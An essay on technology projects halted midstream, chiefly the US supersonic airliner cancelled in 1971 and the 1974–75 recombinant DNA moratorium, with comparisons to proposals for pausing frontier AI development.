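# Technology projects halted midstream, what made the halts last, and how frontier AI compares

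## What counts as a halt, and when a halt has held

Governments, companies and scientists sometimes stop a large technology project when it is well under way. In 1971 the United States Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner while Boeing was building two prototypes. In 1974 a committee of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain genetic experiments, and scientists at a conference the next February agreed on terms for resuming them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear test explosions in 1958, but three years later the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. A few halts have lasted for more than half a century, while others ended as planned or failed.

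Past halts of technology projects are now cited in arguments about frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. In July 2026, almost 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to pace that work, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026) by the legal scholar Oren Perez. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that the many people who doubt anyone can hold back such a valuable technology underrate the record, because dangerous weapons are remembered better than machines that were never built. Whether the record supports Maas depends on what counts as a halt, and the existing lists group very different things together.

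### A decision to stop work already begun

A halt is a decision to stop a project after someone has committed money, people or results to it. The decision can come from a legislature, a ministry, a company's board or the researchers themselves, and it counts as a halt whether the motive is to save money or to prevent an accident. Writers on AI governance often mean something narrower. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), the main goal of a halt is to stop the advance of AI capabilities everywhere, chiefly by controlling computing hardware. Under the wider definition, an agency that shuts down one programme has halted it, even if its rivals continue theirs.

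Some technologies on the lists never became projects. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the AI Impacts research group, which studies the future of AI, collects cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. A case can qualify even if no one had started work on the technology. One investigated case in the group's companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, is geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. The list puts its value at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, and attributes the lack of progress to opposition from scientists and environmental groups, which has inhibited the necessary early experiments. Such a case can show how a taboo forms, but not how anyone stops a project that already has a workforce, contractors and a half-built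 machine.

The same list includes Germany's 2011 decision to shut down its nuclear power plants. Those plants worked and had customers, so Germany was withdrawing a product already in use. AI models have also been withdrawn after release. By Perez's account, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, one of which had been publicly released three days earlier. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The order restricted who could use models that were already complete and did not affect the company's ability to build another.

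In a forum comment about a survey of some 160 candidate cases, Maas sorted them into delay, restraint, and abandonment after development. Midstream halts are easy to miss in this scheme. A project that stops with its prototypes half built doesn't fit neatly into either restraint or abandonment, because its developers chose to build the technology but didn't finish it.

Technical failure is harder to separate from a halt, because the people who end a project have reasons to call it hopeless and its supporters have reasons to call it nearly done. A project was halted if its engineers had a workable route and someone declined to fund it or forbade it. If they knew of no way to make the machine work, the project had already failed. Maas warns against the common mistake of assuming in hindsight that an abandoned technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced for it.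 The warning is fair, but it is just as easy to assume wrongly that an abandoned technology was viable. Maas counts among the abandoned technologies the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year effort to build thinking machines. DARPA, the US military research agency, ended it in the early 1990s in favour of applied uses such as modelling nuclear explosions. That looks like a halt only if someone at the time could have named a route to the thinking machine. The best available test is what the people closest to the work believed when the decision came, though they sometimes disagreed.

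### Stopping for good and stopping for a time

A cancellation is a halt meant to be permanent. A moratorium, or pause, is a halt meant to end on a date or when some condition is met. Law dictionaries define "moratorium" differently. Merriam-Webster's law dictionary, which FindLaw's *Moratorium* reproduces, includes the sense "a waiting period set by an authority." USLegal's *Moratorium Law and Legal Definition* defines it as a suspension of activity until a future event or the resolution of a matter, and includes voluntary suspensions. The biologists' 1974 moratorium fits the USLegal definition better, since they had no legal power over anyone.

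One good example is the 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different sources) until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year to review progress. That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where most participants concluded that the research should go on under strict guidelines. Scientists had "universally observed" the moratorium in the meantime, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

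The moratorium did not fail when the experiments resumed, because it was meant as a pause rather than a cancellation. The scientists who called for it wanted time to assess a risk and a set of rules for working with it, and they got both. A fairer criticism is that the condition for ending it was weak. The letter set no threshold for how much evaluation would be enough, and scientists in the field both proposed the terms and decided when the evidence met them. *Trust in Science*, a later comparison with the debate over gene editing, describes Asilomar as refining and partially lifting the ban rather than ending it outright.

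A pause fails when the people it covers resume work before its condition is met, as the Soviet Union did when it resumed nuclear tests in 1961 without a test-ban treaty. It also fails if the authority behind it gives up and lifts it before the condition is met. A pause can also become a cancellation. In 2025 President Trump ordered US funding agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties such as easier spread or greater deadliness. The White House policy that followed bars federal money for seven kinds of such work, and 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain suspended, according to a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). The temporary stop on those seven kinds of research has become indefinite.

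### Three measures of holding

A cancellation holds if the work stays stopped despite attempts to restart it. A pause holds if those it covers comply until someone properly lifts it. People can disagree about whether a particular halt meets these definitions, so it helps to ask separately how long the halt lasted, how much of the work it covered, and whether it survived a serious attempt to restart the work.

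A halt's duration runs from the decision until substantially the same work resumes, or until the present if it has not. Duration is informative for cancellations but means little on its own for pauses, because a pause has to be measured against its own condition for ending. The 1974 moratorium lasted about seven months. An American pause on gain-of-function funding ran from October 2014 to December 2017. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, removed it once the government had issued a framework for reviewing such projects (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The funding pause lasted longer than the moratorium, but that alone does not show that it held better.

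Coverage is the share of the relevant work that stopped. Work can continue in another country, with another funder's money, or just outside the forbidden category. The 2014 pause applied only to federal funding for projects on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The biologists' letter applied worldwide but named only two types of experiment, and related activity continued. Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford University filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium.

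An attempt to restart is serious if an organisation commits money or legal power to it. A speech or a magazine article does not qualify. This measure addresses a weakness in the other two, which do not show why a halt lasted. A cancelled project may lie untouched for sixty years because the halt was strong or because nobody wanted the machine. If no one has tried to restart a project, the halt has lasted but its strength is unknown.

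The American supersonic airliner shows how the measures can give different results. The halt looks very strong by duration, because no American supersonic airliner carries passengers 55 years after the vote. It was weak by coverage, because Britain and France went on with Concorde, which flew scheduled services from 1976 to 2003, and the Soviet Union flew its own airliner. There have also been attempts at a restart. NASA spent the 1990s developing technology for a successor, but the programme ended without an aircraft. Boom, a private American company, is now working on one that could enter service around 2029. Congress stopped Boeing's aeroplane completely but did not stop supersonic passenger travel, so how successful the vote looks depends on which of the two is being measured.

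### Candidate explanations

Why some halts hold is the harder matter, and four notions serve as candidate explanations. All of them still need testing against cases.

Authority is the power to stop the work and the means of using that power, which can be money, law, command or professional standing. A halt might last because one body controls something the project needs. Maas offers some support for this, naming strong ownership of a technology by a single institution as a feature of past restraint.

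Cost here means remaining cost, the money that someone must still spend to finish the project. Money already spent doesn't count, because halting can't recover it. A high remaining cost is easier to refuse when the project offers no profitable uses along the way, another feature that Maas lists, or when a substitute technology does the job well enough. One such substitute, the intercontinental ballistic missile, matters in several of the military cases. It is a rocket that sends a nuclear warhead on a high arc through space to a target more than 5,500 kilometres away in roughly half an hour.

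Rivalry is the pressure to continue that comes from believing a competitor will finish first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the version that dominates debate about AI, in which a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme.

Restart cost is the money, time and skill needed to resume a halted project. If teams have scattered and factories have closed, a halt might last even after the people who ordered it change their minds. Their change of mind may be enough to undo it if everything needed is still in place.

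### The cases

The table lists nine halts by date. For a cancellation, the dates run from the start of the project to the decision to stop it; for a pause, they run from the beginning of the pause to its end. The nuclear ramjet was a cruise missile engine that would have heated incoming air with a reactor, and the nuclear rocket would have heated hydrogen in a similar way. The reasons listed are those that decision makers gave, except for the Soviet aircraft, where they come from later histories. The entry for the 2014 funding pause follows *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017), which linked the pause to safety breaches at federal laboratories handling anthrax and avian flu.

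In 2026, US agencies proposed replacing rules linked to two of the older cases. *'Lightning speed'* (Revell, 2026) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration proposed noise standards for civil supersonic aircraft on 30 June. The standards would replace a 1973 ban on supersonic flight over American land, according to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026). That ban restricts the use of such aircraft and came two years after Congress had stopped the project. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of the recombinant DNA moratorium.

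| Project | Dates | Who halted it | Stated reason | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test explosions | 1958–1961 (pause) | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Talks on a test ban | Pause collapsed in 1961 |
| US nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–1961 | President Kennedy | Useful aircraft still remote | Never completed |
| US nuclear ramjet | 1957–1964 | Defense Department | Cost; no military need | Missile never flew |
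| Soviet nuclear-powered aircraft | 1955–1960s | Soviet government | Cost; missiles as substitute | Never completed |
| US biological weapons | 1943–1969 | President Nixon | Uncontrollable effects | Renunciation in force |
| US supersonic airliner | 1963–1971 | Congress | Cost, noise, environment | None in service; overland ban under review |
| US nuclear rocket | 1955–1973 | Nixon administration | Budget cuts | Never flew |
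| Recombinant DNA experiments | 1974–1975 (pause) | Committee of biologists | Unassessed hazards | Lifted as planned; guidelines under revision |
| Gain-of-function funding | 2014–2017 (pause) | US government | Laboratory safety | Lifted in 2017; new federal limits since 2025 |

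## Authority over money: the US supersonic airliner, 1963 to 1971

Authority over money is the power to end a project by refusing to pay for it. It works when a project has one payer and nobody else can or will take over the funding, and it needs no law against the work. An agency that awards research grants has less of this power, because a laboratory can sometimes find another funder. The American supersonic transport (SST), an airliner, had little chance of finding one. Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, describes it as the first civilian aircraft programme that the US government sponsored and directed. Manufacturers and airlines put in some of their own money, but most of the funding came from the Treasury.

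The supersonic airliner programme had cost nearly a billion dollars by the time Congress stopped it in 1971. In 1963 President Kennedy had named three findings that could justify stopping it. By 1969 government reviewers had evidence for all three, but President Nixon continued the programme. Congress could have ended it in any year by declining to fund it, so the question is why it did not do so until 1971.

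### An answer to Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and Soviet designers were working on a rival, the Tupolev Tu-144. American manufacturers dominated the market for long-distance jets, and they and the federal aviation agencies feared losing it, along with export earnings and national prestige. In June 1963 Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes, and Kennedy announced an American programme the next day. *The Supersonic Transport*, a history written soon after the programme ended and plainly sympathetic to its opponents, likens the episode to the nuclear arms race, since the Americans responded to other countries' plans for a supersonic airliner by planning a faster one.

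The economic case was weak from the start. Kennedy's proposal relied on market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST program." The wish to beat Concorde also made the aeroplane harder to build. Air friction heats an aircraft's skin, and aluminium can't take the heat much above twice the speed of sound, so a faster aircraft needed titanium, which cost more and was harder to work.

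Noise was another problem. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people below hear as a loud bang called a sonic boom. The boom is heard along the whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal set limits of 1.5 pounds in cruising flight and 2 pounds during acceleration. It predicted some scattered public reaction at 1.5 pounds, and likened 2.5 pounds to "close range thunder or explosion."

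The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw the project, held a design competition. Boeing won it at the end of 1966 with a "swing-wing" aircraft, whose wings were to spread out for take-off and landing and sweep back for supersonic flight. By 1968 Boeing had found that the machinery for moving the wings was too heavy. The FAA could accept a less economical aeroplane of the original size, build a larger one with a louder boom, or cancel the project. It chose the larger aeroplane. An official had already described the agency's priorities to the *New York Times* in October 1966: "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The design weight reached 750,000 pounds, more than double Kennedy's figure of 350,000, and the expected boom rose to 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration.

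The same happened with engine noise, when the FAA chose a much louder General Electric engine over a relatively quiet one from Pratt & Whitney. The physicist Richard Garwin later told Congress that the SST would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. He put the SST at 125 perceived noise decibels, against a limit of 108 for new subsonic jets. Every ten decibels correspond to a tenfold increase in sound power, so a gap of 17 means a factor of about fifty. The Transportation Department disputed the comparison, but the technical witnesses agreed with Garwin.

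### Kennedy's three stopping conditions

A preset stopping condition is a finding named in advance as a reason to end or change a project. Kennedy's message to Congress in June 1963 contained three: technical problems that could not be satisfactorily overcome, unsatisfactory economics, and a sonic boom that caused "undue public disturbance." The proposal also set decision points at which the government could redirect or end the programme.

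The FAA had evidence on public disturbance as early as 1964, when it subjected the 300,000 people of Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot, below Kennedy's limit for cruising flight. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster, which led to payments of $218,000. In a poll at the end of the test, 73 percent of residents thought they could learn to tolerate booms of that strength.

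Although 73 percent of the people polled had said they could get used to the boom, more than a quarter had not, and the boom from Boeing's later design would have been about 50 percent stronger. General Jewell Maxwell, who directed the SST project, still maintained in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom as they had accepted other drawbacks of modern transport. The government's science advisers grew sceptical that airliners could ever fly supersonically over populated areas, but the FAA went on assuming in many of its market forecasts that they would.

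Nixon took office in January 1969, when Boeing was due to submit its revised design, and ordered two reviews of the programme. A committee of senior officials from several departments ran one of them and divided the work among panels. Its economics panel found "a large element of doubt" about whether the SST could compete with subsonic jets. The environmental panel concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would consider the sonic boom intolerable. The balance-of-payments panel found that the foreign threat, the original reason for the programme, was not materialising, since Concorde had problems with noise, range and operating cost that put its own viability in doubt.

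Garwin, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, led the other review with a panel of outside technical experts. The Garwin Report recommended that the government end the development contracts and stop supporting the prototypes.

On 23 September 1969 Nixon announced that the programme would go ahead. His main reason, like Kennedy's, was that the United States should "continue to lead the world in air transport." He made one concession to the critics, promising that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States. That promise looked doubtful by August 1970, when he told schoolchildren that in 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half.

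*The Supersonic Transport* concludes that all three of Kennedy's conditions had come about. That seems right, but a supporter could have disputed it. Boeing did have a workable design, now with a conventional fixed wing, and "a large element of doubt" falls slightly short of a finding that an aircraft will lose money. A promise to fly below the speed of sound over land could be presented as a solution to the boom, although it shrank the market. Such arguments were easy to make because Kennedy gave no figure for satisfactory economics or undue disturbance. The proposal did give figures for weight and overpressure, but the FAA did not hold to them. Garwin told Congress that each time Boeing missed a specification in its contract, the agency issued a new one for a less desirable aeroplane.

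Firmer wording would have helped only to a limited extent, because the programme's own sponsors judged whether the conditions were met. The FAA supervised Boeing and also wanted the aeroplane to succeed. A bad finding had no automatic consequence, so someone who had publicly backed the project would have had to decide to give it up. A sponsor in that position can usually find a reason to continue, whether it is a government agency in 1969 or an AI developer assessing its own models today.

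The administration also tried to keep both unfavourable reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin obtained the committee's papers later in 1969, but the Garwin Report stayed secret until long after the debate ended. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had written in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance." But in April 1970 he endorsed the programme, citing the president's broader view of the problem and faith in American industry. "I am a soldier," he explained to a congressman. When a senator wrote to ask the other members of the committee, they replied that their views had not substantially changed.

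The written targets gave Garwin a baseline for showing Congress how far the aeroplane had drifted from what the government had ordered. They were useful as evidence for Congress, which by then was the only body likely to make a different decision.

### How Congress came to refuse

The SST met little opposition in Congress at first. In 1969 Congress approved Nixon's request for the aeroplane by a lopsided margin, much as it had earlier requests, even though the review committee's papers were already public. Senators Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson of Washington, Boeing's home state, chaired committees and subcommittees that controlled billions of dollars of other spending, so their colleagues had good reason not to oppose them over one aeroplane.

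Public opposition had begun with a few people working in their spare time. In March 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist who helped run a particle accelerator at Harvard and MIT, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with the Harvard biologist John Edsall. Shurcliff wrote press releases on weekday evenings, drew maps of the "bang zones" that regular flights would create, and built a machine in his attic to address newsletters to some 4,000 members. He also compiled a handbook, which sold more than 100,000 copies after Friends of the Earth helped expand it in 1970. The League raised most of the money for the wider campaign.

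In early 1970 Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on the SST as a White House fellow, brought the opposing groups together in the Coalition Against the SST. The Coalition was good at countering supporters' economic arguments. It helped persuade fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, to publish statements opposing the aircraft. The Transportation Department sent every member of Congress a map of the subcontracts each state could expect. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, drew a second map for the Coalition, showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received.

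Russell Train, chairman of President Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, was one damaging witness. He testified in May 1970 that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners could raise the water content of part of the stratosphere by 50 to 100 percent. The added water might warm the earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. The science was unsettled, and researchers soon worried more about nitrogen oxides in the exhaust than about water. But such fears were much harder to dismiss as scare stories once a senior Nixon official had raised them.

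The votes followed quickly, as the table shows. The figures count members for and against the aircraft, however the clerk phrased the question.

| Date | Chamber | Decision | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | Approves funds | 176 | 172 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Refuses funds | 41 | 52 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Refuses funds | 204 | 215 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Refuses funds | 46 | 51 |
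| 12 May 1971 | House | Votes to revive the project | 201 | 197 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Rejects the revival | 37 | 58 |

The Senate's first refusal to fund the SST did not end the programme, because both chambers have to agree on a spending bill. House and Senate negotiators put the money back, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). Opponents in the Senate then filibustered the compromise, and supporters twice failed to win enough votes to end the debate. On 2 January 1971, according to the Eno Center, Congress settled for stopgap funding of the whole Transportation Department until 31 March and agreed to vote separately on the SST before then.

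The House voted first, rejecting further funds by 218 to 204 and confirming the decision by 215 to 204 on a roll call, as Reuter reported in *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. The amendment it passed, from Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois, deleted $134 million for the prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971).

The Senate voted six days later, and Time's *How the SST Died* describes the contest for the last few votes. The aircraft's supporters counted 49 senators against it and 47 for it, with two absent and two Republicans wavering. If Nixon won over both, the vote would be tied, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew was ready to break the tie in the aircraft's favour. Nixon telephoned John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky. Margaret Chase Smith of Maine learned by letter that the president had cancelled the closure of a naval shipyard on the state's border. Smith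 showed the letter to reporters, and both senators voted no. Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who had previously supported the aircraft, also voted no, explaining that the mail had run heavily against it. By Time's count, Nixon lost 17 Republican senators in all.

The House rejected the funding by eleven votes, and the Senate then rejected it by five. Some popular accounts describe the result as closer than it was. The National Security Journal's *At 2,071 MPH, Boeing's 2707 Was Faster and Bigger Than Concorde* says Congress ended the programme by a single vote in the Senate.

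Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress asking what had influenced their votes, and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental arguments would have been enough alone. *The Supersonic Transport* puts more weight on budget priorities when money was tight. Politicians' later explanations of their own votes may be unreliable, but the two accounts are broadly compatible. Concerns about noise and the atmosphere made the SST a national issue in an election year, and its cost gave members a reason to vote no that did not depend on unsettled science.

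Foreign competition mattered less than it had in 1963, even though it was much more visible. The Tu-144 had flown in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969, while Boeing had yet to finish a prototype. Supporters warned to the end that the country would lose exports and leadership, but a majority in each chamber had evidently come to doubt that the race was worth winning.

### Another payer, or a change of mind

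Another funder or a change of mind in Congress could still have undone the decision. After the Senate vote, the administration hinted at a search for private capital, government-guaranteed loans or a semi-public corporation, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. It is unclear how far it had developed any of these ideas. At a White House briefing before the vote, the press secretary, Ron Ziegler, denied having told reporters that officials were examining other ways to finance the prototypes. He said he had only assumed that people would make suggestions if the Senate refused the money. *Supersonic flight*, an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 30 March, mentioned a possible consortium of American and Japanese aviation interests but called private rescue a slim hope. No such backer took over the programme, which is the best evidence that the government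 was the only payer.

Congress came closer to reversing itself in May, when the House took up a bill that included money for closing the programme down. Representative Edward Boland of Massachusetts proposed spending the money on building the aircraft instead (League of Conservation Voters, *SST II*, 1971). The leaders of both parties supported the revival, and the House agreed by 201 to 195 and then by 201 to 197 (The Harvard Crimson, *House Revives SST*). In his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon promised that the SST would not go into production "until all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied." This was another stopping condition that the administration would judge for itself. A week after the House vote, the Senate removed the $85.3 million (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*) by a much wider margin than in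 March.

The halt had now survived a serious attempt to restart the work, though one made within eight weeks of the halt. Stopping also cost money. Right after rejecting the revival, the Senate voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in the SST, as The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported. The $155.8 million it approved was nearly twice the $85.3 million the House had wanted to spend on continuing, though the smaller sum would have paid for only the next stretch of work. The House cut the payment to $97.3 million, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Move* (1971). The dispute ran until 29 July, when the House voted 307 to 99 to accept a Senate amendment on the termination funds, as recorded in Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 144*. The end of the project also led to 7,500 layoffs at Boeing, in an industry already in recession, according to HistoryLink,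 an online encyclopedia of Washington State.

### Concorde, with two payers and a treaty

Like the American airliner, Concorde had poor economics and a problem with its sonic boom, yet it went into service. Britain and France had agreed to build it in a 1962 treaty that split the costs equally and had no provision for either side to withdraw. In October 1964 Britain's new Labour government, facing a financial crisis, told France that it wanted to reconsider the project. France insisted on going ahead. British ministers received legal advice that France could take Britain to the International Court of Justice and might win heavy damages, and in January 1965 they confirmed that Britain would stay in.

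Concorde's development eventually cost several times the original estimate. Only the two national airlines, British Airways and Air France, put it into regular service, with fourteen aircraft between them. Congress could end the American project by declining to fund it, and would then owe contractors some compensation. If Britain had stopped paying for Concorde, it might have owed France damages, and France could still have tried to finish the aircraft alone.

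The comparison has its limits. A British government normally commands a majority in Parliament, so no independent legislature could overrule ministers as Congress overruled Nixon. Concorde was also easier to build than the American design, because it was slower and could use aluminium. And besides the treaty, British ministers in 1964 had jobs to protect and did not want to antagonise France, which had vetoed Britain's application to join the European Economic Community the year before. Still, the British government wanted to stop early in the project and found that it could not do so cheaply. Kennedy and Nixon faced no such obstacle, but they did not want to stop.

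### The ban on supersonic flight over land

The 1971 votes only withheld federal money. A company with enough private funding could still have built a supersonic airliner and flown it between American cities. In 1973, the FAA banned civil supersonic flights over the United States.

The FAA rule barred civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States and its territorial waters, though the FAA could authorise exceptions for tests in designated areas. The FAA first proposed the rule in April 1970, while Congress was still paying for the SST. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it on 28 March 1973, although *The Supersonic Transport* dates it to 1972. It took effect on 27 April 1973, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973).

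The rule limited speed because the FAA did not know how to limit the boom directly. It had no evidence for setting an acceptable overpressure, and pilots could read their Mach number but had no way to measure the boom that reached the ground. The agency rejected calls to shut off research, saying that abandoning a new technology was no rational substitute for its controlled growth. But it put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly. One commenter objected that nobody would finance a small supersonic aircraft without knowing whether it could operate, since a company would have to pay for design, prototypes and testing to find out. The FAA replied that the industry should weigh that risk against the potential market, and that the public should not have to bear it.

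The commenter had a point, since the agency has granted only four special authorisations for supersonic flight over land in the rule's history, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). It is harder to say how much the ban delayed a successor to the SST. The ban removed routes that the FAA's forecasts in the 1960s had counted on, but it left ocean routes open, and Concorde found few buyers even for those. DLA Piper lists limited interest from manufacturers among the reasons earlier efforts to loosen the restrictions achieved little.

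In an executive order signed on 6 June 2025, President Trump told the FAA to repeal the ban. The deadline was 3 December 2025, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig. The agency missed that date, published a proposal on 2 July 2026, and had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight* page gives mid-2027 as the target for both this rule and a companion rule on noise, including at take-off and landing. The House passed a bill in March 2026 that would force the agency to lift the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July.

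The proposal would replace the speed limit with the kind of noise limit that the FAA could not write in 1973. Under the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), an airliner could exceed Mach 1 over land if its operator showed that no boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot would reach the ground. Operators would mainly rely on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends a shock wave upwards as it descends. If the aircraft flies at the right altitude, in the right weather and only modestly above Mach 1, the wave turns back before reaching the ground. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this on 10 February 2025, flying under one of the special authorisations.

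Final approval would therefore reopen the country only to supersonic aeroplanes much quieter than the one Congress refused to fund. The proposed limit is about a twelfth of the average boom in the Oklahoma City test. Boeing's design would have produced a boom of 2 pounds per square foot in cruise, eighteen times the limit.

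## Authority of a profession: the recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 to 1975

Professional authority is the power of respected people in a field to get their colleagues to stop work without legal force. Colleagues who refuse may lose standing with the people who review their papers, judge their grant applications and send them materials. Congress could refuse to fund the supersonic airliner, and US agencies could later refuse to fund pathogen research. The eleven biologists who wanted a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 could only ask for it by letter, and the people who now want a pause in AI work are in the same position.

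Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA. They then put the plasmid into a living bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. The result is still almost entirely a bacterium, with foreign DNA making up less than one part in a thousand, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The worry was that even one added gene might make a harmless microbe poisonous, resistant to antibiotics or able to cause cancer.

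### A phone call and a letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave up one of his own recombinant DNA experiments three years before he asked anyone else to do so. His laboratory planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, though he had no power over either of them. Fredrickson, a former director of NIH, writes in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Berg sounded out other scientists and decided that autumn to postpone putting the DNA into bacteria. Yi recounts that Mertz later found a much easier way to join DNA, but sterilised the molecules she made instead of putting them into bacteria.

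Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford soon used the easier method to join two plasmids and grow the result in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal meeting of specialists in New Hampshire. Two researchers who heard the talk asked the chairs for time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the remaining participants decided, after about half an hour, to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the problem and to publish the request.

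The Academy turned to Berg. By then some of the scientists asking for plasmids wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Berg's committee met for one day in April 1974 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and agreed to ask everyone to wait. The committee released its letter on 18 July, and *Science* printed it on 26 July.

The committee asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. The first was making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before putting other animal genes into bacteria, as Boyer and Cohen had already done with frog genes. It also called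 for the meeting that took place at Asilomar and asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee to write guidelines.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 scientists, all chosen by Berg, came to the Asilomar conference centre on 24 February 1975. About 90 were American, and the rest came from twelve other countries. David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT who had signed the letter, opened the meeting by warning that if the participants could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

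Agreement was hard because there was little evidence about the hazards, and the moratorium had halted some of the experiments that might have supplied it. When a panel on plasmids proposed a long scheme of restrictions, James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, called for ending the moratorium without them. Watson had signed the letter too, and Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, asked what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, proposed what he called biological containment. Researchers would work with bacteria and viruses weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory, which would give some protection if the physical barriers failed.

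On the third evening, lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident. A technician who fell ill could sue the head of the laboratory, and one speaker suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning Brenner proposed a vote on a formula: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Shortly before lunch Berg called a vote on the whole statement, and only four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

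NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The final version appeared in June 1976. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) stated that the rules were meant to govern research that NIH supported. They prohibited some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment. The lowest level, P1, was that of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At the highest, P4, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine.

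Researchers accepted the guidelines in exchange for permission to resume the halted experiments. The guidelines covered far more work than the moratorium had, including the experiments with animal genes that the Berg committee had left to each scientist's judgement.

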